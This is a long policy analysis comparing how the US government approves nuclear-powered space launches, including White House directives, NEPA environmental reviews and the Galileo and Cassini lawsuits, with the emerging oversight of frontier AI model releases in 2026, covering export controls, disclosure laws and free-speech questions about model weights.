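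A second memorandum, the White House's *Large-Scale Scientific or Technological Experiments with Possible Adverse Environmental Effects* (1963), required the president's approval for any experiment that agencies expected to have significant or protracted adverse effects.

President Carter's December 1977 directive, PD/NSC-25, replaced both memoranda. Its ninth paragraph required the president's approval for any spacecraft carrying more than 20 curies of the more toxic radioactive materials or 200 curies of the less toxic ones. One small plutonium heater holds about 33 curies, so it needed the same approval as Cassini's 400,000 curies. Buenconsejo and colleagues tried several times to find out why the threshold was so low, but nobody could tell them.

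### The rest of the 1977 directive

The other eight paragraphs have nothing to do with rockets. They cover any large-scale scientific or technological experiment that might have major and lasting effects on the environment or on "other areas of public or private interest". The procedure, which Buenconsejo and colleagues reproduce in full, works roughly as follows:

1. The head of the agency proposing the experiment tells the director of the science office, early enough for the government to change, postpone or cancel it.
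2. The agency writes a detailed evaluation of the experiment's importance and its possible environmental effects.
3. The director and the chairman of the Council on Environmental Quality, another White House office, check that the agency has properly weighed the need for the experiment against the possible harm. If they have too little information, the director can ask for more studies or start an independent one.
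4. The director recommends a decision to the president, who must approve any experiment that may have particularly serious or protracted adverse effects. The head of the agency can approve less serious ones.
5. After approval, the government publishes the experiment's purpose, benefits and expected effects, as far as national security allows.

If an experiment has major implications for national security, the president's national security adviser chooses the procedure case by case. The State Department must be notified of any experiment that could have such effects in other countries.

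The directive also covers experiments that would probably provoke allegations of lasting harm, even if the agency is confident that the allegations are false. An agency therefore cannot avoid the procedure by calculating that the risk is tiny. The rule is sensible where official estimates may be wrong, but it lets critics trigger a White House review through loud objections alone.

The third step is to decide whether the experiment is worth its risks. The nuclear safety panels left that question out of their reports, and Harold Price said he could not answer it for Nimbus. The last step is the weakest, because the public may learn about an experiment only after the president has approved it.

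A federal test of spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the climate would be an obvious candidate for this procedure. An agency that trained a very capable AI model might also fall under it, because the wording isn't limited to physical effects. The procedure applies only to experiments that agencies propose to undertake, so it wouldn't cover a private company's model.

NSPM-20 replaced only the ninth paragraph of the earlier directive, with a sentence that refers readers to NSPM-20. The other eight paragraphs were almost certainly in force in August 2019 and probably still are. A presidential directive normally stays in force until a president withdraws or replaces it, and the White House would have had little reason to amend one paragraph of a directive that had lapsed. The Federation of American Scientists' list *Presidential Directives* shows that the government has declassified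 the earlier directive's whole text.

However, there is no well-known case of an agency using the procedure for experiments. One possible reason is that the directive doesn't set a numerical threshold for how large an experiment must be, so each agency can conclude that its own experiments don't qualify. The threshold for launches, by contrast, was set in curies, and every mission with a plutonium generator or heater since 1977 has gone through a safety panel.

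### How the White House used its power

The White House's decision could be brief, as it was for New Horizons, the probe that flew past Pluto. The director of the science office cited the Energy Department's safety analysis, the panel's evaluation and NASA's accident plans, then wrote, "I concur with your recommendation and hereby approve your request". In the passage that Buenconsejo and colleagues quote, the director doesn't explain why the risk was acceptable or what made the mission worth it.

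The White House reportedly gave its approvals up to three months before launch, and sometimes in the same month, but the reports don't give exact dates. The table uses this timing to estimate when officials approved four of the best-known missions.

| Mission | Launch | Probable period of approval | Director of the science office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassini | October 1997 | July to October 1997 | John Gibbons |
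| New Horizons | January 2006 | October 2005 to January 2006 | John Marburger |
| Curiosity | November 2011 | August to November 2011 | John Holdren |
| Perseverance | July 2020 | April to July 2020 | Kelvin Droegemeier |

The directors normally gave the approval, but it is less certain that one did for Perseverance. NSPM-20 came out 11 months before the launch, and if NASA treated the mission as Tier II, its own administrator, Jim Bridenstine, could have approved it.

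Officials who had worked on the New Horizons and Curiosity approvals told Buenconsejo and colleagues that the White House review, where the final decision was made, took less than a week and gave little chance to engage with the material. They described it as a scripted exercise in which everyone knew the outcome beforehand. The whole approval process averaged more than six years. Buenconsejo and colleagues found no documents showing who in the science office had taken part in past decisions, how often they met or whether they had asked any further questions.

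As of 2019, the White House had never refused a launch. It does not seem to have sent one back for more work either, and a review lasting less than a week left little room to do so. Eight missions needed approval under the 1977 rules or their successor, from Galileo to Perseverance, and all eight flew. That record alone proves little. By the formula for safe Shuttle flights,

$$p=1-0.05^{1/8}\approx 0.31$$

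so eight approvals in a row are compatible with an approver who would refuse up to 31 percent of requests. The officials' own accounts are much better evidence that the decision was a formality.

The approval requirement still had a large effect on the work that came before it. The analysts had no guidance on when to stop, and the panel's questions gave them more to do. NASA and the Energy Department treated the panel's comments as orders because its report would go to the White House, although some panel members said the agencies were free to ignore them. Some of this work probably made launches safer, though part of it was wasted.

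A dispute over Perseverance shows that a White House ruling in 2017 would have been more useful than a signature in 2020. In 2017 the Energy Department decided to analyse only the differences between this mission and Curiosity's, instead of writing a new safety report. It told its laboratories to stop changing their computer models and to suspend safety experiments while it reviewed whether they were relevant. The panel objected and warned that it might not finish its work in time for the launch. All five coordinators, including NASA's, signed a memo to the department in February 2018. There was no formal way to settle the argument, although it mattered a good deal. By 2019, after changes to the models, the estimate of expected deaths had risen 17-fold.

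### Who decides now

Under NSPM-20, only government launches in Tier III still go to the White House. The director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy may approve civilian launches or refer them to the president. Requests for military and intelligence launches go through the national security adviser, who has no power to approve them, so only the president can approve those launches.

In the lower tiers, the agency that wants the launch decides whether to approve it. Jared Isaacman, for example, announced SR-1 Freedom and would probably make that decision if he is still NASA's administrator.

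Sending the decision to the White House would not entirely remove this conflict of interest. SpacePolicyOnline attributes the April 2026 plan for space reactors to the science office. In it, the White House also told the Defense Department to pursue a reactor in space by 2031 if funding is available. The office that would approve a Tier III civilian launch is therefore also promoting the technology.

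The 2019 rules did give the White House more information about upcoming launches. Any agency planning a Tier II or III launch must brief the science office every year on the progress of its safety analysis. Agencies must also list their launches of smaller radioactive cargoes. A briefing gives officials less formal power than a veto, but they can act on a briefing held three years before launch, while the design is still easy to change.

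The sponsor remains responsible after approval. NSPM-20 leaves all the sponsor's other legal obligations in place, and NASA's rules for nuclear missions have a section on work that continues after authorization. According to Buenconsejo and colleagues, federal, state and local agencies start planning for a possible accident about three years before a launch and run exercises in the final year. For New Horizons and Curiosity, the agencies placed monitors around the launch pad to detect particles small enough to stay in the lungs. This planning costs about $8.2 million per mission, roughly a fifth of the $40 million that Buenconsejo and colleagues estimate for the whole process.

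### Licensing private launches

A private company applies to the Secretary of Transportation, who has the final say in all three tiers. A company launching a reactor with highly enriched uranium would need the secretary's licence but not the president's approval, whereas NASA would need White House approval for the same reactor. This is probably because Congress gave the secretary the licensing power by statute, and a presidential memorandum cannot take it away.

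The secretary must consult whichever other agencies seem appropriate about Tier II and III applications. The Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board examines a private mission only if the secretary asks it to. The secretary must brief the science office within 120 days of accepting an application. The White House gave the department a year to publish guidance for applicants on how officials would judge an application and which safety standards would apply.

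This is the closest launch precedent for a private AI release, because the official who decides does not run the mission and the company can read the guidance before it designs anything. The secretary isn't completely neutral, since the same statute also requires the department to encourage commercial launches. But it is easier to refuse one company while promoting its industry than to refuse a mission you run yourself.

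The government also has its own reason to control private launches. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a country is responsible for what its companies do in space and liable for damage their launches cause abroad. No comparable treaty makes the United States pay if an American company's AI model causes damage in Canada.

### The June 2026 order

The White House issued Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new route for attacks. The order gave the Treasury and the national security and cybersecurity agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for models that reach the threshold on a classified hacking test.

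Under this framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The 30 days are counted back from this first limited release, which may come well before the public one. If partners get the model two months before the public does, the government could get it about three months before the public release.

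The early access is also meant to give defenders a head start. The order directs officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Spending 30 days repairing those flaws could make a model's release safer even if nobody changes the model, whereas delaying a rocket launch by 30 days does not in itself make the launch safer.

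The White House says it does not approve private releases. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new AI models. This wording limits only that section and does not stop an agency from using a power it already has under another law.

### The withdrawal of two models

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

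Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals. A company that sells access to a model around the world would probably struggle to comply at short notice without switching the model off. The withdrawal cannot have been a routine use of the new framework, because agencies still had seven weeks to design it. The department also has only a minor role in that part of the order, as one of the offices the designers must consult.

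Conner's description seems partly right. Once the government has forced one company to withdraw its best models, a polite request to another is harder to refuse. But one forced withdrawal and one request are little evidence of a system. In an ordinary licensing system, a company knows what it needs permission for, whom to ask and what standard it has to meet.

The framework could answer these questions, but it was still unpublished in October. Conner lists some of what outsiders could not find out, including which models it covers, who has been allowed to read it and whether a participating developer can share its model with foreign governments. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

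### What each system puts in writing

| | Government nuclear launch | Private nuclear launch | AI model release in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | Public guidelines on dose and probability | The same guidelines, plus guidance for applicants | A classified test for coverage; no public criteria for release |
| Who decides | Agency head, science office director or president | Secretary of Transportation | The developer, unless the government uses another power |
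| Record of reasons | Safety analysis and, in the higher tiers, the reviewers' report; the approval itself may be very short | Safety analysis, if the department's rules require one | Developers' own reports; the government's framework is secret |
| Responsibility afterwards | Sponsoring agency; the US is liable to other countries | Company; the US is liable to other countries | Developer, under ordinary law |

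The launch rules are clearest about who decides. A reader of NSPM-20 can tell which official is accountable for a particular mission. The June order names an official to determine which models are covered. It names nobody to decide whether a covered model is safe enough to release. This fits a voluntary scheme, but it becomes a problem when the government intervenes anyway, because the company has no obvious person to persuade.

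Neither system has a standard that guarantees approval. The approver can refuse a mission that meets every launch guideline, or approve one that misses a guideline. Both documents say that they create no rights anyone can enforce in court.

Nuclear power plants on the ground are approved under firmer criteria. According to Buenconsejo and colleagues, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes risk goals for them, such as less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to the reactor's core. Once the commission certifies a design, the certificate lasts 15 years, and the commission can change the design only in limited circumstances. A company therefore knows what standard it has to meet and can rely on the approval once it is granted. But the process can take more than a decade and cost up to a billion dollars, and an AI model would be obsolete long before it was approved.

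### The case for a political decision

Safety reviewers can estimate the chance that a launch will kill someone, but they have no special authority to say whether a mission to Saturn is worth that risk. An elected president, or a presidential appointee, has a better claim to make that judgement for the public. The same applies to the decision to release an AI model that would help both hospitals and criminals.

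The White House can also weigh the competing goals of different agencies. NASA, the Energy Department and the Defense Department need launches to do their work, while the Environmental Protection Agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission exist mainly to prevent harm. Buenconsejo and colleagues thought the science office could settle disagreements between them. For AI, the Commerce Department might care most about exports, the intelligence agencies about hacking and the State Department about allies. If the White House didn't settle their disagreements, a developer could get three conflicting answers.

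A third advantage they mention is "political top cover", where a senior official's approval protects the people below from blame. This could help if it let a cautious agency raise objections without fear. It can also weaken accountability, which is supposed to be the main reason for having a politician decide. If NASA relies on the White House's approval and the White House relies on NASA's recommendation, each can blame the other after an accident.

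### The case against

The record suggests that a political approver is a poor check on technical mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 20 missions reaches the White House with a serious flaw that the reviewers missed, and that a week of reading catches 1 in 10 of those flaws. The White House would then catch one flaw in every 200 missions. The eight missions from Galileo to Perseverance launched over 31 years, and at that rate 200 missions would take nearly 800 years.

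Officials have little expertise partly because the decisions are so rare. Almost six years passed between the launches of New Horizons and Curiosity, and nearly nine between Curiosity and Perseverance. Political appointees and staff on loan from other agencies had usually moved on by then, so their replacements had to learn the job. AI releases would give officials much more practice. If six companies each released four major models a year, the 24 decisions would take one official almost half the year at a week each. A president could not give that many decisions much thought, so most of them would have to go to somebody with technical knowledge.

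The approver also faces pressure to say yes. By the last three months before a launch, the agency has built the spacecraft, and a delay can mean missing the planets' alignment. Perseverance had a 1 in 960 chance of releasing plutonium, so an official who approved the launch without reading anything would have had a 99.9 percent chance of seeing no release, while refusing would certainly have angered the agency. AI developers can apply similar pressure once they have announced a release date, and the June order begins with a commitment not to "stifle" innovation with burdensome regulation.

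Favouritism is a much bigger danger for AI than for launches. The missions that the White House approved under the 1977 rules belonged to the government, so a refusal would not have sent customers to a rival company. AI developers compete for customers, and a company that goes 19 days without its two best models could lose contracts to rivals. The power to help choose trusted partners is also valuable, because a bank or software firm with early access can repair its systems before its competitors can. An administration could use either power to reward its friends or to win concessions unrelated to safety. This doesn't show that the administration did so in June, when there may have been a sound security reason to act.

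Leaving the decision to the organisation that owns the technology can work under some conditions. The US Navy and the Energy Department jointly run the naval reactor programme and approve its designs. Buenconsejo and colleagues report more than 6,700 reactor-years of operation without, by the programme's own account, any release that harmed people or the environment. But the programme has used similar designs for decades, so it has far more experience with them than anyone has with a new AI model. The Navy's own sailors also live beside the reactors, so a careless decision would hurt the Navy first. A launch accident or a misused model would mostly harm people who don't work for NASA or the developer.

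On balance, a political decision is easiest to defend when officials have to weigh unlike things, such as scientific knowledge against cancer deaths, or when the harm could cross borders. It is hard to defend as a last technical check. For a private product, it also needs a published standard and written reasons, and the government could provide both without revealing its classified test. For the June withdrawal, it could state what kind of ability caused concern, what had changed by 1 July and which official made each decision. Other developers would then know what to avoid, and Anthropic would have something specific to dispute if it thought the government had treated it unfairly.

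## Public comment and court challenges

The public can take part in the environmental review of a nuclear launch, but not in the safety review or the final approval. Anyone may read the agency's account of the risk, object in writing, and sue if the agency skips a step. Opponents sued over the Galileo, Ulysses and Cassini launches, and lost each time. California and the European Union now require AI developers to publish some safety information, but developers don't have to ask for public comment before they release a model.

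### The steps of an environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires a federal agency to write a detailed statement before any major action that could significantly affect the environment. Until 2025, rules from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the act, laid down the steps:

1. The agency publishes a notice of intent, which describes the mission and asks what the statement should cover.
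2. It publishes a draft statement on the likely effects and the alternatives, including not flying. For a nuclear mission, the draft summarises the risk assessment.
3. Anyone can comment, for at least 45 days.
4. The agency publishes a final statement. It must answer substantive comments, either by changing the analysis or by explaining why it has not.
5. At least 30 days later, the agency issues a record of decision, which gives its choice and its reasons.
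6. If important facts change before the launch, the agency writes a supplement and repeats steps 2 to 5.

The agency does not have to choose the safest option. In Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council (1989), a case about a ski resort, the Supreme Court held that the National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to make informed decisions but does not prohibit unwise ones.

NASA went through the steps twice for Mars 2020. It finished the first statement in November 2014 and decided to proceed in January 2015. Clayton dates the mission's final Safety Analysis Report to July 2019, so NASA made its first public decision four and a half years before the full analysis was ready. NASA issued the supplement in January 2020 because the risk estimate had risen so much.

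A 1990 article on Galileo in the journal *Space Power* describes the difficulty of timing an environmental impact statement. An agency that writes its statement early has little detailed data to show the public, but if it waits for the data, it may have to abandon a project after spending heavily on it. NASA tried to avoid this with Galileo by completing a general statement in November 1988, using data from earlier missions, and a second one in May 1989 that drew on the final safety analysis.

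The public saw unusually detailed figures, but only five months before the launch. NASA had written in the first statement that it could still delay or cancel. In the second, it dropped the option of waiting until May 1991 because a later launch on the same vehicle would have essentially the same environmental effects. That reasoning was sound but limited, since a delay makes a launch safer only if someone uses the time to make improvements.

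### The part the public does not see

The environmental review runs alongside the safety review, and the two share a risk calculation, but outsiders have very different rights in each.

| | Environmental review | Safety review |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | What could the mission do to people and the environment, and what are the alternatives? | Is the sponsor's risk analysis good enough? |
| Main documents | Draft and final statements, which the agency publishes | Safety Analysis Report and Safety Evaluation Report, which agencies often keep to themselves |
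| Who can comment | Anyone | The reviewing agencies |
| Use in court | Opponents can sue if the agency breaks the environmental rules | None directly, because NSPM-20 creates no right that anyone can enforce |

The Galileo panel finished its Safety Evaluation Report before the launch but refused to publish it. The Los Angeles Times' *Beverly Hills Youth Plays Key Role in Launch Battle* describes how the mission's opponents learned of it anyway. Robert Rich, a 19-year-old summer intern in a congressman's office, had been asking about the mission on behalf of constituents, chiefly his sister, an environmental lawyer. Officials apparently took him for a congressional aide, met with him for several hours, and let him read the report's three volumes and take notes.

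According to Rich's notes, Leven Gray, NASA's coordinator on the panel, said the report would stay classified until launch approval so that the public and the media could not influence the decision. Gray swore in an affidavit that the quotation was "not factual". Whatever Gray said, the opponents went to court without a copy of the report, which recorded where independent reviewers had changed the sponsor's analysis.

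There are good reasons to withhold drafts and sensitive pages. Reviewers may write more frankly if their drafts stay private, and a few details could help a saboteur. But neither reason justifies withholding a whole finished report until after the decision.

### The suits over Galileo and Ulysses

The Florida Coalition for Peace and Justice, the Christic Institute (a public interest law firm) and the Foundation on Economic Trends sued in Washington in late September 1989, about three weeks before Galileo's launch. They argued that an accident could spread plutonium over a heavily populated part of Florida, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989).

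On 10 October, a federal judge refused to halt Galileo's launch. A three-judge appeals panel upheld the ruling on 16 October, according to the University Daily Kansan's *Courts allow NASA to launch Atlantis* (1989), and the spacecraft launched two days later.

The *Space Power* article lists three points from court rulings of the time, all of which came up over Galileo: an agency need not study the effects of people's fear of a project, the environmental review is not a forum for debating public policy, and the agency need not analyse the worst case. The last point weakens Michio Kaku's later complaint that NASA had ignored the maximum accident for Cassini, at least as a legal argument. The rules did require agencies to discuss unlikely catastrophes when the evidence was incomplete, but only those supported by credible science.

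The same groups then amended their suit to cover Ulysses and to stop Galileo before its two passes by Earth, WISE International reported. They asked Judge Oliver Gasch to delay Ulysses by at least a year. The government said the delay would cost $350 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). The groups lost again, and Ulysses launched in October 1990.

### The Cassini suit

The Cassini case is the clearest example of how a court treats disputed risk numbers. The White House approved the launch on 3 October 1997, ten days before the planned launch date. On 7 October, the Hawaii County Green Party and the Florida Coalition for Peace and Justice sued to postpone the launch until 23 October. Their lawyer, Lanny Sinkin, had worked on the Galileo suit. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled on the case in *Hawaii County Green Party v. Clinton* (1997).

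The plaintiffs claimed that NASA had not properly weighed the risks against the benefits, had manipulated its results to predict the least possible harm, and had not seriously considered solar power. They also argued that NASA's probabilities for Cassini were probably guesswork, because it had badly underestimated the chance of a Shuttle disaster like Challenger's.

Judge David Ezra applied two standards that courts use for most environmental statements. The agency must have taken a "hard look" at the consequences, and its decision must not be "arbitrary" or "capricious". Ezra wrote that the court could not "second guess the expertise" of the agency and could only check whether it had considered everything it was required to. He found that NASA had. On solar power, for example, NASA had explained that sunlight at Saturn is 1 percent as intense as at Earth. The plaintiffs' evidence was mostly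 general research on plutonium and criticism of earlier missions, and little of it concerned how NASA had reached its decision on this mission.

Timing also counted against the plaintiffs. They complained that nine days was too short to challenge a launch. Ezra replied that the president is not a federal agency under NEPA, so the White House's approval was not open to review. NASA's own decision had become final by about 15 August, nearly eight weeks before they sued.

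To get an emergency order, the plaintiffs also had to show that the harm to them from denying it clearly outweighed the harm to the government from granting it. NASA said that each day of delay would cost it $1 million and the Air Force up to $100,000. Leaving a fuelled rocket on the pad was also dangerous. Ezra weighed these harms against NASA's estimates that the chance of cancer deaths was about 1 in 100,000 from a launch pad accident and 1 in a million from an accidental reentry.

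The judge's reasoning was partly circular, because it relied on NASA's disputed estimates to conclude that the plaintiffs faced little risk. This may not have changed the result, though. Ten days of delay would have cost about $11 million. Even with Kaku's figure of 200,000 deaths, a one-in-a-million chance of reentry gives an expected harm of only about $2.6 million, at $13 million per death. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, the expected harm would have been $2.6 billion, far more than the cost of delay. The plaintiffs needed specific evidence that the probability was higher, but they offered an analogy with the Shuttle instead.

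Wind and a software problem then delayed the launch by two days, and the plaintiffs returned to court with a more specific objection. A grand jury had just indicted people connected with a supplier, Solid State Devices, over substandard parts in the Titan rocket and the Cassini probe. NASA had known about the problem for at least two years but had kept quiet because of the criminal investigation. NASA showed that it had tested the parts and replaced those that failed. Ezra wrote that without such proof "this would be a different case", and again refused to stop the launch.

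He also declined to examine NASA's quality control in general, since the legal question was whether NASA had complied with NEPA. People who commented on the environmental statements could not have raised the faulty parts because they did not know about them. A review can look open and still omit information that would change an outsider's view of the risk.

### Whether a court could have caught the Shuttle estimate

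Despite these rulings, the law places some limits on the numbers an agency can defend. In 1983, in a case about car airbags, the Supreme Court held that a decision is arbitrary if the agency's explanation runs counter to the evidence before it.

NASA's 1985 estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of booster failure might have failed that test. NASA had a study showing about one failure in 40 launches, and the nuclear safety panel had told it several times that its estimate was too low. A judge could have seen that NASA had no data for its estimate without calculating the right one. But the plaintiffs would have needed those documents in time, and some of the best evidence was in the part of the process that agencies keep closed.

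### What public involvement achieved

The clearest result of the environmental review is disclosure. Without it, NASA would have had much less reason to publish, six months before the launch, the 17-fold increase in expected deaths for Mars 2020. Critics of Galileo, Ulysses and Cassini took many of their arguments from NASA's own statements. According to the Los Angeles Times, critics of Ulysses insisted that NASA's documents showed a solar-powered craft could have done the job.

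Officials had some reason to be frustrated. The Washington Examiner's *Leftists in Orbit* accuses Cassini's opponents of gross exaggeration supported by quotes taken out of context. An agency that expects to be quoted out of context may write more defensively, making its statements less useful to everyone else.

Protest also seems to have improved preparations for an accident. The Idaho National Laboratory's second official history, *Atomic Power in Space II*, reports that the Galileo protests and lawsuit contributed to establishing pre-launch contingency planning. Orlando Weekly's *Early fallout from plutonium launch* reports that Alan Kohn, the emergency officer for Galileo and Ulysses, threatened to go to the protest groups and so got $10,000 to protect 20,000 government workers, or 50 cents per worker.

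It is hard to find a change to the design of Cassini or Mars 2020 that anyone credits to a public comment. The lawsuits did not delay a launch, and two rounds of comment did not win over Cassini's opponents. *Protest Space* (1999), a Virginia Tech thesis, calls their campaign the first coherent international protest against the US space programme. The protesters described the risk as environmental, global and moral. An environmental impact statement can address the environmental risk with numbers, but it does little to answer the moral objection to exposing people to plutonium without their consent.

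Other public scrutiny can come even later. *Space Exploration* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reviewed how NASA had assessed Cassini's risks and was published seven months after the launch.

### How the route has narrowed since 2025

The environmental route has become weaker for both commenters and plaintiffs. In February 2025, on President Trump's order, the Council on Environmental Quality removed its NEPA rules, including minimum comment periods. It made the removal final without changes in January 2026, after a comment period (Council on Environmental Quality, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, 2026).

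The act still requires agencies to invite comments when they announce a full environmental statement. It does not clearly require them to invite comments again on the draft, when people can first see the risk figures. Whether they must do so now depends largely on each agency's own procedures. The Energy, Defense and Transportation Departments were among the agencies that published narrower procedures in July 2025, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Agencies Significantly Narrowed NEPA Requirements, Changes Effective Immediately* (2026).

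NASA changed its own rules in 2026 and said one aim was to "streamline public notices". The new rules took effect immediately, with 30 days for comments afterwards. NASA Watch's *NEPA at NASA* (2026) quotes the agency's explanation that the need for speed made earlier comment "contrary to the public interest". NASA had some reason to hurry, because its old rules relied on White House rules that had lapsed, but they had lapsed in April 2025, more than a year earlier, so NASA was partly responsible for the urgency.

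TechFreedom's *NASA Should Seek Public Comment on Implementing NEPA* argues that NASA had to take public comments first because the change affects private companies. TechFreedom is not a defender of environmental review, since it also wants NASA to declare that NEPA does not apply to activities in outer space.

In May 2025 the Supreme Court made these cases harder to win. Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. A lower court had rejected an environmental statement of more than 3,600 pages because it did not examine closely enough the extra drilling and refining that the railway could cause. All eight justices who took part disagreed. The majority opinion makes three points:

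- Courts should give agencies substantial deference on what to study and in how much detail.
- Agencies need not study the effects of separate projects.
- A flaw in the statement does not by itself justify cancelling the approval, unless the agency might have decided differently without it.

The second point matters little for launches, because a plutonium release would be a direct effect of the launch. The third could matter a great deal. If opponents proved that a mission's risk estimate was ten times too low, NASA's lawyers could argue that the error would not have changed the agency's decision, since NASA confirmed its decision on Mars 2020 after a 17-fold increase in the risk estimate.

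Private launches are also getting less scrutiny. An August 2025 order directed the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses them, to eliminate or speed up environmental reviews, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Timeline of NEPA in U.S. Space Policy* (2025).

Even before these changes, a reactor did not always get a full environmental impact statement. For DRACO, a planned test of a nuclear-powered rocket, the military wrote an environmental assessment, a shorter document that is enough if the agency expects no significant effect. The U.S. Space Force's draft *Finding of No Significant Impact* reached that conclusion. The government cancelled DRACO in 2025, so nobody learned whether the finding would have survived a lawsuit. SR-1 Freedom, the reactor mission that NASA plans to launch in 2028, may be the first real test of the weaker rules.

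### What the public gets before an AI release

NEPA does not cover a private company's decision to release a model, because the company is not a federal agency. Even if the government licensed models, the act addresses harm caused through the physical environment, so it would be poorly suited to assessing the risk of a cyberattack on a bank.

Developers instead publish two kinds of document. A safety framework describes in general how the company tests its models and what it will do if one is dangerous. A system card reports the tests and safeguards for a particular model, usually on the day the model is released. Developers first published both voluntarily, but laws now require something like them.

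| Law | What the public gets | What officials get |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Large developers' safety frameworks, and a report on each new model by the time it is released | Reports of serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and summaries of risks from the developer's own use of its models |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers' safety frameworks | Reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
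| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A summary of the training data and, where the code calls for it, summaries of the safety documents | The full safety framework and a detailed report on the model |

California lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why. This is better than removing it silently because readers learn that something is missing, as they do when an outside assessor can reveal that a company refused to confirm something.

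A system card is like a final environmental statement issued without a draft for public comment. People can criticise it, and the developer may fix the next model in response, but the criticism comes too late to affect the release the card describes. NASA also had to compare flying with not flying, whereas developers seldom publish a comparison of releasing a model widely, giving it to selected partners and withholding it.

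In early 2024, the Commerce Department asked for public comment on AI models with downloadable weights as a class. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) responded with a long list of the models' benefits and a warning about free-speech limits on regulation. The request resembles NASA's first statement on Galileo, which dealt with the general question before the details were ready, but there has been no second stage to cover the details for AI models.

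Even disclosure laws face legal challenges. xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to describe their training data, arguing that the law forces developers to speak. A judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026 but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win (Sokhansanj and Arnold, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Lawfare, 2026). If xAI wins on appeal, developers may challenge laws on safety frameworks in the same way.

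### Obstacles to a comment period

To comment usefully on a model, people need to know what it can do, but the most important details may be the most dangerous to publish. Readers can do almost nothing with NASA's account of how a falling spacecraft breaks open a plutonium capsule, but they could do harm if they learned exactly which steps of making a pathogen a model helps with, or which unpatched software flaws it found. A summary would avoid this risk but leave outsiders with little to check.

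Trade secrets are a bigger problem for frontier AI than they were for Cassini, since NASA had no competitor waiting to copy its generator. Publishing a draft system card two months early would show rivals what was coming and how good it was. Developers also have an interest in calling embarrassing information a trade secret, so someone else would have to judge such claims.

Public comment would also delay releases. The old NEPA rules required at least 45 days for comments and another 30 before the decision, or 75 days in all, not counting the time to respond to comments. A developer that releases four major models a year has about 91 days between releases, so these waiting periods would take up most of the time each model would otherwise be the company's best.

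These objections are strong for models that run on the developer's own computers, because the developer can still act on comments after release. They are weaker for downloadable weights, which nobody can recall. However, a waiting period for downloadable weights also faces the most direct free-speech objections.

### Whether model weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, when the government blocks publication in advance. This issue never arose in launch approval because nobody argues that a plutonium generator is speech.

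Programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, but model weights work mainly as instructions for a machine, according to Rozenshtein (2024) in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. On this view, weights are not speech, and the government can regulate them because of what they do, much as it regulates other dangerous tools.

Barthold (2026) focuses on model output in *AI + 1A*, arguing that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and decide what a model should refuse to say. The Supreme Court recognised a similar right for social media companies in Moody v. NetChoice (2024).

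Both sides could be partly right. The numbers in a model file might not be speech, but a ban on using the file still cuts people off from things they want to read. Much probably depends on why officials restrict the model. Rozenshtein's argument looks stronger if they restrict it because it can break into hospital computers, since they are then regulating a function, while Barthold's looks stronger if they restrict it because they dislike its answers about politics.

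In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, go to court to keep a film banned, and prove that the ban is justified. The court must also rule quickly.

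A launch-style procedure would need large changes to meet those conditions, because launch sponsors have to show that their missions are safe and they aren't entitled to an answer by any deadline. Courts can move fast enough for AI. In 1971 a judge halted publication of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court ruled 15 days later that newspapers could print them. By comparison, Anthropic's two models were unavailable for 19 days.

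### The June 2026 order and the courts

A federal agency that wants to impose a rule normally has to publish a draft, take comments and give reasons, and anyone the rule harms can ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. Heath argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) that the June order on frontier models relies on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass both rulemaking and the courts.

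The voluntary framework is hard to challenge in court. A developer that joins has agreed to it, and one that stays out faces no formal penalty to challenge. Export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days after the order, are even harder to challenge. Congress has exempted most decisions under the export control law from the ordinary rules on public comment and court review. Anthropic could still have argued that the government had violated its constitutional rights, but it could not simply have asked a judge whether the decision was arbitrary, as Cassini's opponents did.

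Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing system, because the government acted after the release and without a clear standard. It notes that the administration had been feuding with Anthropic over military uses of its models, so outsiders could not tell whether safety was the real reason. Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. A court that could demand the government's reasons might have determined whether safety was the real one, or at least given the government a chance to clear itself.

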